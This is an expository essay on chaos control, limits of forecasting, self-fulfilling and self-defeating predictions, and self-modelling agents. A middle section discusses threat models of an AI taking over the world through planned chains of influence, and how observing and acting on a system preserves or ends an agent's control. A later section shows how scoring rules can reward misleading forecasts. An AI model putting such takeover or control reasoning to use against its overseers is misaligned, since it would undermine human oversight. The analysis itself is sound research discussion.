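Ott and colleagues designed their method for systems whose equations nobody knows. The experimenter records the system running freely, finds unstable orbits in the record and chooses the one that gives the best performance. She then measures how errors near that orbit grow and shrink, and how the orbit moves when she slightly changes a control, such as a valve. When the system happens to pass close to the orbit, she adjusts the control to remove the growing part of the error, and the rest shrinks by itself.

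The weaker an agent's pushes, the longer it has to wait. In the doubling example, pushing only a tenth as hard would make the wait about ten times as long. By Ott and colleagues' formula, it would make the wait about 15 times as long in the two-dimensional system they simulated. Random noise can also knock the system off its orbit, and the system then wanders chaotically until it next passes close to the orbit. In their simulations, this happened less often when the noise was weaker.

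Chaos can even be an advantage, because small pushes can hold a chaotic system to any of many patterns but can only slightly change a system that repeats one stable pattern. Ott (2006) reports in the encyclopedia article *Controlling Chaos* that experimenters have used this method on mechanical systems, lasers, heart tissue and chemical reactions.

The article also describes a different use of chaos, in which small pushes send a system to a distant target. In 1982 NASA scientists began planning a visit to a comet due in 1985. They redirected an old spacecraft that had little fuel left instead of launching a new one. They could do this because its motion under the gravity of the Earth and Moon was chaotic, so small manoeuvres could change its path greatly. Unlike holding an orbit, steering this way requires a good forecast of where each push will lead.

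Prediction can also make up for slow reactions. In some systems, each cycle ends before the controller can measure it and calculate a push. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) solves this by calculating each push one or more cycles ahead. The original method doesn't apply directly to systems that lose no energy, such as frictionless pinball, but *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* extends it to them.

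### When changing course is expensive

The player and the experimenter can change course easily, but a factory that has to hire staff and buy machines can't. *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) uses a model of an agent adapting to a changing environment to test whether agents that can't adjust easily need long forecasts.

In one version of the model, the agent is a firm choosing how much to produce in each period. The most profitable amount, θ, depends on a price that the firm can't control. If the firm produced X₀ last period and produces X now, its loss is

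½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − X₀)²

The first term is the cost of producing the wrong amount, and the second is the cost of changing production. The second cost is proportional to the square of the change, so a sudden change of four units costs four times as much as four changes of one unit. This makes long-range forecasts more useful, since a firm with early warning can change production gradually. Each period, the firm receives a new forecast of θ for every future period. A forecast's accuracy depends only on how far ahead the forecast period is.

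Millner and Heyen prove that the firm's best choice is a weighted average of its current production and its expected values of θ. The table gives the weights if the firm counts each period's losses 5% less than the previous period's.

| What the firm takes into account | Weight when α = 1 | Weight when α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Its present production | 39% | 72% |
| Expected θ this period | 39% | 9% |
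| Expected θ next period | 14% | 6% |
| Expected θ two periods ahead | 5% | 4% |
| Expected θ three or more periods ahead | 3% | 9% |

When change is expensive, the firm looks further ahead, but it also changes less in response to any forecast. A firm with an α of 8 is very inflexible, since any firm with an α above 3 follows less than a tenth of the variation in θ. Even at an α of 8, forecasts for ten or more periods ahead have a combined weight of only 0.6%.

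To compare short and long forecasts, Millner and Heyen imagine that the firm has a fixed total amount of accuracy to divide among its forecasts. The firm would put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead. Even when change was very expensive, it would put almost none into forecasts more than ten periods ahead.

Every distant period eventually becomes the next one, so the firm will later receive an accurate short-range forecast for it. The firm gains more from that forecast's accuracy than it loses by waiting for it. A simpler calculation largely ignores these later forecasts, so it can make improving long-range forecasts look more valuable. It considers only a very slight improvement, which could be worth more for distant periods because the firm knows less about them and would have more time to adjust.

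Long-range forecasts matter more in some other situations. In an online appendix, Millner and Heyen show that the firm would spend more on them if all its forecasts were very weak compared with what it already knew, although they consider this case unrealistic. Their model also assumes that change is always possible, though expensive. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, gives the example of farmers, who can't switch crops a few months after planting. A farmer choosing a hardy crop because of El Niño needs her forecast before she plants, because a better one in July would come too late for her to switch.

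The model is also limited because it assumes that an error of a given size always costs the firm the same amount, so no future state is especially dangerous. It also assumes that the firm has no effect on the price it predicts. Millner and Heyen therefore think the model suits a town adapting to climate change better than a world trying to limit it.

### The dispute over pinball

Heninger and Johnson argue that there is a low limit on how well any agent can do some tasks, because doing them well requires predictions that chaos makes impossible. This limit would apply even to a superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than any human, which many people assume would be far better than people at almost everything. Heninger uses pinball as an example and argues that an agent can't plan a consistently successful strategy if it can't predict what will happen.

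AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the argument to stories in which an AI takes over the world by saying one carefully chosen thing to one person. The remark changes how that person speaks to someone else, and a long chain of events follows as planned. Such a chain would almost certainly pass through something chaotic, so no intelligence could plan it from the start. The objection is convincing as long as the AI can't intervene again.

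The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that the pinball calculation shows nothing about skill, because it leaves out the player. Raising the limit from 12 bounces to 120 would not change the conclusion about players. Experts catch the ball on a flipper, aim, and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Gwern says they can play for days without losing a ball, and usually stop because they are tired.

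Heninger had described the same technique and took it as evidence that even experts can't master the chaotic part of the machine. They can't, but this doesn't limit them to low scores, because they can score without sending the ball there. They don't need to predict how the ball would move in that part, just as an agent that always takes the action with the greatest reward doesn't need to predict what it can avoid.

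Gwern also argues that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. In the fivefold system, if the player's nudge comes three bounces after she looks, a 0.1 mm error in her measurement will have grown 125 times, to 12.5 mm. To compensate, she would have to measure 125 times more accurately. A quicker player could use a much less accurate camera, and one who could nudge harder could bring the ball back from further away.

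Gwern's main example is the fusion reactor. The hot gas inside is so chaotic that it would escape within milliseconds, but simple controllers can contain it because they react very quickly. Some systems can even be stabilized without observing them. For example, a pendulum can balance upside down if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough.

AI Impacts accepts part of this. It agrees that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board. It also says that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their methods every day as new errors grew.

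### What feedback can't replace

The need for constant adjustment limits the critics' argument. If the player's camera fails for five bounces, an error of 1 mm will grow to more than 3 metres, which is wider than any pinball machine. An agent that steers a chaotic system has to keep watching it and stay able to act on it. Anyone who can block either of these can end the agent's control, even if they are less intelligent than the agent.

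Better prediction can't always make up for delay, either. If vibration shifts the ball by 1 mm just after the player looks, and she can't respond for three bounces, the ball will be 125 mm off course however accurately she measured. Kostina and colleagues' result extends to fixed delays, so a slow controller can still keep the average error finite, but that error may be far too large for the task.

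An opponent can also counteract corrections. Suppose two players nudge the same ball, one to keep it on the path and the other to drive it away. If the second player sees the ball just as quickly and can push just as hard, she can cancel every correction, and any error will keep growing. Being smarter won't help the first player with this, though it might help her find a way to stop her opponent from playing. An opponent can also choose some moves at random, which makes them hard to anticipate.

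People can't correct some choices afterwards, such as what to plant or how to build a rocket. They can still reduce their need for a forecast by choosing something that works in many conditions, such as a hardy crop. But if the best choice depends on exactly what a chaotic system will do beyond the forecast horizon, a more intelligent agent still can't identify it.

Under the data-rate theorem, a controller needs more information when errors grow faster, and every strategy fails below the threshold. The difficulty of controlling a system is therefore related to the difficulty of predicting it, although some critics say otherwise. With three bits per bounce, the player can control the ball indefinitely, even though she couldn't have predicted a hundred bounces in advance. The theorem therefore also contradicts Heninger's claim that an agent can't do consistently well without predicting what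 will happen.

Heninger and Johnson showed that there is a limit on forecasts, and therefore on any plan that fixes every action in advance and depends on the details of a chaotic system. Their critics showed that this limit doesn't apply to an agent that can observe and correct quickly enough, or that can reach its goal by a more predictable route. Neither side has shown how many important tasks allow an agent to correct its actions along the way.

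The dispute therefore doesn't settle how much a superintelligence could do. To do better than people, it would only have to predict or react better than they do, and it could do that while still far below any limit set by chaos. AI Impacts doubts that people using narrower AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

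## Predicting something that reacts to the prediction

People often change their behavior in response to a prediction, which a pinball can't do. For example, a driver who hears that a bridge will be crowded may take another road. Better instruments can't solve this problem, because the forecast changes what happens.

### A box that does the opposite

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone types in a prediction of which light will flash next, and the box flashes the other one, so no prediction typed into it will be right. The box is a counterpredictive system, meaning a system that receives a prediction of its behavior and then does something else.

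A programmer could build the box in an afternoon from parts that follow deterministic laws. A friend who sees someone type "green" can be sure that the red light will flash, as long as she doesn't type her own prediction into the box. Even someone who has to type "green" can know the result in advance and correctly write "red" on a piece of paper before typing.

### Guessing a secret prediction

Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that keeping a prediction secret is sometimes not enough to stop a person from reacting to it, because she may be able to work it out herself.

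Suppose a woman is choosing between tea and coffee, and she cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about what she drinks. She knows everything the predictor knows about her, and she has time to work out whatever follows from it. If the predictor's information implied that she would choose tea, she could work that out and choose coffee, and the information would have implied something false. Scriven concluded that the information must either contain an error or imply no prediction. Learning more about her wouldn't help the predictor if she learned it too.

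In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that the proof tacitly assumes that the predictor and the woman can both finish their calculations. But the predictor has to work out what she will calculate, and she has to work out what the predictor will calculate, so the time each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose each can finish only by having more computing time than the other. If the woman has ten minutes, a predictor with nine would fail to predict her, but a predictor with eleven would succeed. So for any predictor there could be a person it can't predict, but a predictor with more time could still predict that person. Scriven needed one person whom no predictor could predict, and he hadn't shown that such a person is possible.

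Lewis and Richardson's objection doesn't help anyone predict Ismael's box, because the box receives the prediction and doesn't need to calculate anything about the predictor. With a faster computer, the predictor could enter a prediction sooner, but it would still be wrong.

Scriven's paper is more convincing about how secrets get out. If an insurance company refuses to cover a driver, she can infer that it expects her to crash, and she may start driving more carefully. Acting on a prediction often reveals it. Scriven therefore advised a predictor with a secret source of information to save it for when a lot is at stake, since using it may give it away.

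### MacKay on free choice

The brain scientist Donald MacKay asked what would happen if someone read a complete scientific description of her own brain. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he assumes for the sake of argument that the brain is a machine and that an observer could calculate what it will do next.

If the description includes her breathing rate, reading it may excite her and change that rate. The observer can allow for this by writing down what the rate will be after she reads it. But MacKay thought this was impossible for the part of the brain that takes in the description, because believing the description would change that part and make the description inaccurate. The observer could predict her decision correctly as long as he kept the description to himself, but she would be wrong to believe it.

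MacKay's argument is slightly too strong, because some descriptions of a decision can stay true when the chooser believes them. A suggestible person who reads "you will choose tea" may choose tea because she read it. But that forecast comes true only because she accepts it. If she had rejected it and chosen coffee, she would have been right to reject it. MacKay's main point therefore holds for choices that depend on what the chooser believes about them. An observer may know what she will decide, but she doesn't have to accept his forecast as a settled fact.

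### What the box proves

The box seems to create a puzzle about Laplace's intellect. If the intellect were part of a deterministic universe and knew the universe's laws and complete state, it should be able to predict what the box will do. But if the intellect announced its prediction, the box would make that prediction false.

Ismael answers that determinism doesn't guarantee that any part of the universe could have that knowledge. In Newton's physics, a list of everything an agent has found is never enough to determine the future, because something not on the list could interfere. The agent would also have to know that the list is complete. In relativity, influences from outside the region the agent could have observed can always arrive before the box flashes, as the light of Sirius did in the earlier example.

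In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that an agent could complete its information by a lucky guess. It might find everything there is, get tired of searching, and correctly assume that nothing is missing. Its prediction would then seem bound to be right, yet the box would still falsify it. Dorst's own solution is that laws of nature are only summaries of everything that ever happens. What the box does later helps determine what the laws are, so the agent must have been wrong about them. Dorst acknowledges that this works only if the future doesn't exist yet.

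Garrett and Joaquin (2021) argue in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability* that no such theory is necessary. Their example is the sentence "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because you hear my prediction, you will choose not to", which contradicts itself whether or not the world is deterministic and however much the speaker knows.

Garrett and Joaquin's answer is enough for anyone who wants to know what can be forecast. Ismael also explains where the lucky agent's calculation goes wrong. To work out which light will flash, the agent has to work out what it will announce. If it concludes "red", it has to change its answer to "green", and then back to "red". No answer it announces will be correct, even if all its information is right.

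The box therefore shows that some systems will falsify any definite prediction they receive. It doesn't disprove determinism, since the box itself can be deterministic. A prediction that the box never receives can still be correct. The box also can't make every announced prediction wrong, because if two forecasters type in different colours, one of them will be right.

### Announcing a forecast that allows for the reaction

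Most people react to a forecast because it tells them something useful, not to prove the forecaster wrong, and a forecaster may be able to allow for their reaction. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public forecast often exists even when people react to it. This contradicted the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who had argued in 1928 that allowing for the reaction would never work, because people would react to the corrected forecast too, and then to the next correction.

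Such a forecast is a fixed point, a prediction that remains correct after the system reacts to it. Suppose a forecaster announces what share of drivers will take a bridge instead of a tunnel. Let f(x) be the share who take the bridge after she announces x. Both x and f(x) lie between 0 and 1, and f is continuous, which means a small enough change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

The result f(x) always lies between 0 and 1, so f(x) − x is at least 0 when she announces 0 and at most 0 when she announces 1. Because f(x) − x changes without any jumps, it must equal zero for some x from 0 to 1. If she announces that x, then f(x) = x and her forecast is right. Brouwer's theorem gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once.

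Suppose the drivers react according to the rule

outcome = 0.7 − 0.4 × forecast

If the forecaster announces that 90% of drivers will take the bridge, many avoid it and only 34% use it. To find the fixed point, she sets the outcome, 0.7 − 0.4x, equal to the forecast, x. This gives 1.4x = 0.7, so x = 0.5. If she announces 50%, exactly 50% will take the bridge.

She can also find this number without knowing the rule, by announcing each day whatever happened the day before.

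| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Distance of the forecast from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.340 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.564 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.564 | 0.474 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.474 | 0.510 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.510 | 0.496 | 0.010 |

A forecast of 0.5 + e leads to an outcome of 0.5 − 0.4e, so each correction leaves 40% of the previous error, in the opposite direction. If the drivers reacted so strongly that the outcome changed by more than the forecast did, the errors would grow. For example, the rule could be 1.1 − 1.2 × forecast, with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. The fixed point would still be 0.5, but a first forecast of 0.6 would be followed by forecasts of 0.38, 0.64 and 0.33. Eventually the forecasts would alternate between 0 and 1.

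The correct forecast exists even when this method fails to find it. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) complained that the philosopher Roger Buck missed this when he assumed that their theorem depended on the corrections converging. Smaller corrections can help the method find the correct forecast. If the forecaster uses the second rule but announces the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest one, a first forecast of 0.9 is followed by forecasts of 0.02, 0.51 and 0.503.

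A forecaster who gets only one attempt, as before an election, has to know in advance how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how many of them will believe her. If half the drivers in the first example never heard the forecast and acted as if it were 0, the outcome would be 0.7 − 0.2 × forecast, and the correct forecast would be 58% instead of 50%.

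In economics, Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless forecasters use only a very narrow class of data.

### When the reaction jumps

Scriven objected to Simon's result because voters may react suddenly when a forecast changes the expected winner. Suppose a candidate will get 52% of the vote if the forecast gives her 50% or less. If the forecast puts her ahead, some of her supporters switch to her opponent, and she gets 47%. No forecast is right, because any forecast of 50% or less is too low and any forecast above 50% is too high. But if fewer supporters switched and she still got 51%, a forecast of 51% would be correct.

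Ismael's box has the same kind of jump. Suppose it takes a stated probability of green, then flashes green if that probability is below 50% and red otherwise. A forecast of 49% makes green certain and a forecast of 50% makes it impossible, so no stated probability is right.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) removes the contradiction by making the answer random exactly where the jump occurs. A reflective oracle is an imaginary machine that answers questions such as "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever chance of a yes makes its answers consistent with the program's behavior.

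Suppose the box asks the oracle whether its own chance of flashing green is above 50%, and then does the opposite.

- If the chance were above 50%, the oracle would have to say yes, and the box would always flash red. The chance of green would then be 0, which is a contradiction.
- If the chance were below 50%, the oracle would have to say no, and the box would always flash green, which is also a contradiction.
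- If the chance is exactly 50%, the oracle can say yes half the time. The box then flashes red half the time and green half the time, so the chance of green really is 50%.

A cleverer box might try to catch the oracle out by flashing green whenever its chance of green seems to be near 50%. It asks whether the chance is above 49% and whether it is above 51%, and flashes red only if the second answer is yes. The chance of green is then exactly 51%. The oracle always says yes to the first question, and says yes to the second 49% of the time. (The price that a logical inductor gives to a statement about that price settles near the statement's threshold for a similar reason.)

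Fallenstein and colleagues use a theorem related to Brouwer's to prove that a single oracle can follow these rules for every program at once. The oracle gives the right probability for the box but can't predict which light will flash next. In effect, the predictor and the box are playing a game that the predictor wins if the colours match and the box wins otherwise. Neither can do better than choosing at random, which Scriven had already recommended to people who want to avoid being predicted.

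No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses oracles that are "limit-computable", meaning a program can keep revising its answer to each question until the answer stops changing, though there may be no way to tell when it has. With these oracles, players who don't know the rules of their game or each other's strategies can approach an equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by being the only one to change strategy.

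A forecaster can do something similar without an oracle. Suppose she announces the average of the box's past outcomes, counting green as 1 and red as 0. After a first forecast of 90%, her forecasts are 0%, 50%, 33%, 50% and 40%. After a thousand flashes, they alternate between 50% and about 49.95%. The box flashes green after every forecast of 49.95% and red after every 50%. But if the forecasts are rounded to whole percentages, they are all 50%, and the box flashes green half the time.

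Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a much more general version of this result. A forecaster chooses a list of tests in advance, such as whether her forecasts are right on average for smokers over 60. Some existing algorithms can pass many such tests on any sequence of outcomes. Perdomo converts their output into a single randomised forecasting rule that also passes the tests, up to a small error, when people react to each forecast. Their reaction can change abruptly at any forecast value, and she doesn't need to know it in advance. With the best algorithms, four times as much data halves the error. The guarantee covers only the tests on her list, so she may still fail one that distinguishes 49.95% from 50%.

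### Correct forecasts with bad results

A forecast can be a fixed point and still do harm. Suppose depositors withdraw their money from a bank if they expect others to do so. If a forecaster announces that a share x will withdraw, a share 3x² − 2x³ does. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would therefore each be correct. A forecaster who announces 100% will be right, but her forecast will have caused the bank to fail.

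Repeated correction doesn't reliably lead to the best of the three. A first forecast of 40% leads to 35%, then 28%, and eventually to nearly 0%. A first forecast of 60% leads to 65%, then 72%, and eventually to nearly 100%. A forecast of exactly 50% is correct, but any small deviation from it grows with each correction.

Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite, like the drivers avoiding a crowded bridge, "hermits". If trackers fully believe the forecaster, she may be able to make a correct prediction publicly even when she couldn't make one privately. For example, she may not know whether the depositors would panic if she said nothing, but she can correctly announce that nobody will withdraw.

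A calibrated forecast can also score much worse than another forecast would have. Suppose a student's chance of passing an exam always equals the chance her teacher announces. If the teacher announces 50% for every student, half of them pass, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated in every group. But they don't help anyone tell who will pass, and their average Brier score is 0.25. If the teacher had announced 100% for every student, they would all have passed and the score would have been 0, the best possible. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every calibration test of this kind and still have the worst score available.

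Rewarding the teacher for accuracy wouldn't solve the problem, because announcing 0% for everyone would cause every student to fail, which would also earn the teacher a perfect score.

Rewards for accuracy can lead a forecaster away from a correct forecast. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecaster can't change the event's probability, p. But suppose she forecasts the probability of an accident on a mountain road, and drivers take more care when she announces a higher one, so that a forecast of r makes p = 0.28 − 0.4r.

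| Forecast | Actual chance of an accident | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| 27% | 17.2% | 0.152 |

The honest forecast is 20%, but she gets a better score by saying 27%. That forecast is almost ten percentage points too high, but it makes accidents rarer and therefore easier to predict. This exaggeration might be welcome. But on a road where the honest forecast was 80% and drivers reacted equally strongly, she would get a better score by saying 73%. Drivers would take less care, and the chance of an accident would rise to about 83%. Her score would improve because accidents would be closer to certain.

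*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) proves that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem in every case. The problem can arise even when people react weakly and there is only one fixed point. The paper also proves that if the scoring rule is smooth and the reaction is drawn at random from a reasonable range of smooth possibilities, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. A forecaster who cares only about her score therefore usually has some reason to mislead people, though the gain may be small.

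### Models that change their own data

Machine-learning systems face the same problem when people act on their predictions. A navigation app that predicts a quick journey on a quiet road sends drivers there, and the road fills up. The next version of the app learns from that traffic and sends drivers somewhere else.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general theory of such systems. In this theory, a model is performatively stable if, once it is in use, no other model would fit the resulting data better. Retraining a stable model on new data wouldn't change it. Stability is a version of the fixed point, but a stable model isn't necessarily the best one to use. For the road forecaster, 20% is stable, while 27% is "performatively optimal", meaning it scores best once its own effects are included.

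Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. As with the drivers on the bridge, the data must not change too much when the model changes. Many real systems may not meet this condition, so later researchers looked for methods that work without it.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a very general method for making stable predictions. It works with any "no-regret" algorithm, which updates a model step by step so that its average error ends up almost as low as that of the best single model for the same data. If a company keeps every version of the model that such an algorithm produces and picks one at random for each prediction, the mixture is approximately stable, however strongly people react. In the bridge example, announcing the average of past outcomes is a simple no-regret algorithm, and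 the mixture plays the same role as the oracle's random answers.

A drawback of the method is that the company has to use every version on real people. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that the number of versions needed grows as a power of the precision required. For example, if the remaining instability shrinks with the square root of the number of versions, making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many versions. Some early versions may also be as bad as the second forecast for the bridge, where announcing that 2% of drivers would use it led every driver to use it.

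## Modelling a world that contains the modeller

A forecaster can sometimes stop people from reacting to a forecast by keeping it secret. Secrecy doesn't help an agent predicting a world it is part of, because its own memory and calculations are among the things it has to predict. Such an agent faces separate limits on what it can store, how fast it can calculate and what it can find out. Each limit rules out something different, and none rules out a rough self-model, though people often treat them as a single proof that self-prediction is impossible.

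### What fits in memory

An agent with n bits of memory cannot store a complete copy of itself and also information about the rest of the world, because recording the full state of its memory would take all n bits.

Symmetry can relax this limit. Suppose an agent's memory holds eight bits, and the last four always repeat the first four. The first four then describe all eight. But the memory can be in only 16 states instead of 256, so the agent gives up half its storage to hold a complete description of itself.

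A reader of *Embedded Agency* objected to the size argument because many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, so a part could hold a perfect picture of the whole. Another reader replied that this works only for infinite sets. For example, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, even though the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers. In a finite memory, a part always has fewer elements than the whole.

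A program can, however, contain its own source code. The following instruction shows the trick:

Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Some instructions make anyone who follows them print the instructions themselves. In 1938, the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, now called the recursion theorem. For any calculation that takes a program's text as input, there is a program that carries out that calculation on its own text.

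This doesn't contradict the size limit, because a program's text is not its state. A chess program might have a few megabytes of code but use gigabytes of working memory, whose contents change millions of times a second. The program can store all its code and still have no room for a copy of its working memory. It could work out a later state of that memory from the code, but in general only by running the code, which takes time.

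Size also limits what an agent can do. Lewandowski and colleagues model agents as finite patches of cells, and they point out that such an agent must eventually return to an earlier state. A patch of 20 black or white cells has about a million possible states. If its input never changes, it must start repeating itself within about a million steps, so it can't count to two million.

### Running ahead of the world

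Suppose a computer could calculate the complete state of its own world at twice the world's speed and stored the latest result. After one hour, it would hold the state of the world at the end of the second hour. That state includes the computer's memory, which by then would hold the state at the end of the fourth hour, which includes a memory holding the state at the end of the eighth, and so on. So after one hour, the computer would have to hold descriptions of the world arbitrarily far into the future. A finite memory can do this only if the future is very simple, for example because nothing happens or everything repeats.

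Being part of a world can also slow an agent down. Lewandowski and colleagues note that the world may take several steps to carry out one step of an agent's thinking. An agent that thinks once every ten steps can't track its neighbouring cells step by step, let alone predict each step in advance. It could still predict every hundredth step if those cells had a closed coarse-graining at that scale.

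The blog post *The territory is isomorphic to an equivalence class of its maps* takes its title from a remark by Jonathan Gorard, a mathematician who co-founded the Wolfram Physics Project. Gorard started from the premise that an observation has always passed through layers of perception and theory before anyone can use it. In the discussion that followed the post, one participant argued that a program inside an irreducible larger program can't predict every step of the larger one before it happens, but can get ahead "locally" by discarding information it doesn't need.

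The other participant objected that "locally" suggests a small region, when the region could be any size. If a computer the size of a galaxy were going to do nothing for a billion years, a person could predict its whole future in a moment. People also build computers in which a smaller part can predict the behaviour of the whole. The objection seems right, because how far ahead an agent can predict depends on how much of the detail affects what it wants to know, so a large region may be easier to predict than a small one. The first participant didn't dispute this, and was more interested in whether many different agents would end up keeping the same information, which is the question that natural latents address.

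### What an observer can measure and infer

A small world contains only a notebook, which has a 0 or a 1 written in it, and a lamp, which is on or off. An observer who can read only the notebook can't distinguish all four states of this world. If the notebook has a 1 in it, the observer will reach the same conclusion whether the lamp is on or off.

Here the notebook has too few possible entries. In *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer proved that the problem remains even if the notebook has infinitely many possible entries, enough to give every state of the world its own. The entry is part of the state it describes, so the entry that stands for a state must be the one the notebook contains in that state. Two states that differ only in the lamp contain the same entry, so the notebook can't tell them apart. Breuer concluded that no observer can distinguish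 all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the laws are deterministic or random.

In quantum physics, two systems can have correlations that examining either one alone doesn't reveal. Breuer's theorem implies that an observer can't measure such correlations between itself and another system.

The theorem allows an observer to know a great deal. If the notebook contains a 1 whenever the lamp is on and a 0 whenever it is off, the observer always knows whether the lamp is on. But the observer can't detect from the notebook alone that the two have stopped matching, though someone outside with a second notebook could. The proof also concerns only present states, since an entry about yesterday doesn't have to match what the notebook contains today.

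In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert proved limits on inference that don't depend on the device's size or speed, or on the laws of physics. His "inference device" has a setup, which fixes the question, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. Both depend on the complete history of the universe. A device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "does it have this value?"

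Wolpert proved that for every device there is something it can't infer, such as the opposite of its own conclusion. To infer that, the device would need a setup in which it correctly answered "is your answer to this question no?", but both "yes" and "no" are wrong. He also proved that two devices can't both infer each other's conclusions if every combination of their setups is possible. Someone could then ask device A whether B's answer is yes, and ask device B whether A's answer is no. A is right only if the two answers are the same, and B is right only if they are different, so they can't both be right.

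At most one of two such devices can therefore reliably predict the other. The theorem still allows one of them to do so, and both to predict tomorrow's rain. It also doesn't show that errors will be common, because a device that fails on one contrived question may be right about everything its owner wants to know.

### Whether an agent can find its own horizon

Ganguly (2025) claims a more practical limit in *Dual Computational Horizons*, arguing that an agent can't in general calculate how far ahead it can predict a chaotic system. If that were true, an agent would have trouble knowing when to trust its own forecasts.

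Ganguly defines the horizon as the longest time for which the agent's error stays below some tolerance from every starting state. In a proof sketch, he argues that the agent would have to check its error at every future time to find the horizon. He links this to the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem in every case.

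The sketch doesn't support the conclusion, because Ganguly assumes that the error grows at least exponentially. If the error starts at 0.001 and at least doubles at every step, it must pass a tolerance of 1 by step ten. An agent that checks each step in order is certain to reach one where its forecast fails, even if it doesn't know the growth rate in advance. Its search always stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise in the way Ganguly suggests.

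At each step the agent would still have to consider infinitely many starting states. This can take a lot of work, but if the rule is computable and continuous, and the states lie in a bounded region, the agent can in principle calculate the largest error as precisely as it likes. It can then tell whether that error is within the tolerance, except possibly when the two are exactly equal.

Ganguly also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, by which any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. But the theorems don't show that a statement about forecast errors is one of those statements. To prove that the horizon is uncomputable, Ganguly would have to show that a method for finding it could also solve the halting problem, and the paper doesn't show this.

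A different version of the claim is true. A machine could behave regularly while it runs some program and become chaotic if the program stops. No general method can determine, for every such machine, whether a forecast of regular behaviour will eventually fail. But this example works only because nothing guarantees that the error will grow, so it falls outside Ganguly's assumptions. An agent facing ordinary chaos can estimate its horizon as weather forecasters do, by comparing its old forecasts with what happened.

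### A rough model of oneself

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, John Wentworth proposes that most problems of embedded agents are problems of abstraction, or choosing what to leave out. A street map of New York leaves out potholes, shop fronts and almost every other detail, but it can still show how to get from one museum to another. Wentworth thinks researchers should work out which questions a given map can be used to answer, and how to translate questions about the world into questions about the map.

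An agent that uses such a map to make decisions must also locate itself on the map. Wentworth suggests that the map could contain a pointer, an entry that refers to the agent or its map without copying either. The map must also show what would change if the agent acted differently.

A program that plans a delivery van's route each morning could have a quick method and a careful one. The van should leave 30 minutes after planning begins. Each minute of delay costs £1, and a serious mistake in the route costs £100. The program stores four numbers about itself, taken from its records: the quick method needs 0.2 minutes per parcel and makes a serious mistake on 10% of mornings, while the careful method needs 0.6 minutes per parcel and makes one on 2%.

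| Parcels | Method | Planning time | Expected cost of delay | Expected cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Quick | 12 minutes | £0 | £10 | £10 |
| 60 | Careful | 36 minutes | £6 | £2 | £8 |
| 80 | Quick | 16 minutes | £0 | £10 | £10 |
| 80 | Careful | 48 minutes | £18 | £2 | £20 |

The planner should use the careful method for 60 parcels and the quick one for 80. It has predicted its own speed and reliability without storing any of its reasoning. It can't predict which street it will put first on the route without doing the planning, but it doesn't need that prediction to choose a method.

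The four numbers don't have to be exact either. If the 10% was estimated from 100 mornings, the true rate could easily be 7%. With 60 parcels, the quick method would then cost £7, and the planner would lose £1 a day by using the careful one. A larger error in its self-model would do more harm. If someone moved the planner to a computer half as fast, the careful method would take 72 minutes for 60 parcels and cost £44 in total. The planner would notice the slowdown on the first morning if it kept timing itself.

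Wentworth warns that an agent can't always treat itself as a single box with a speed and an error rate. If parts of the agent have goals of their own, or if it wants to improve how it makes its maps, it needs some account of what is inside the box. He presents the proposal as an intuition about where to look for solutions, and doesn't try to prove it.

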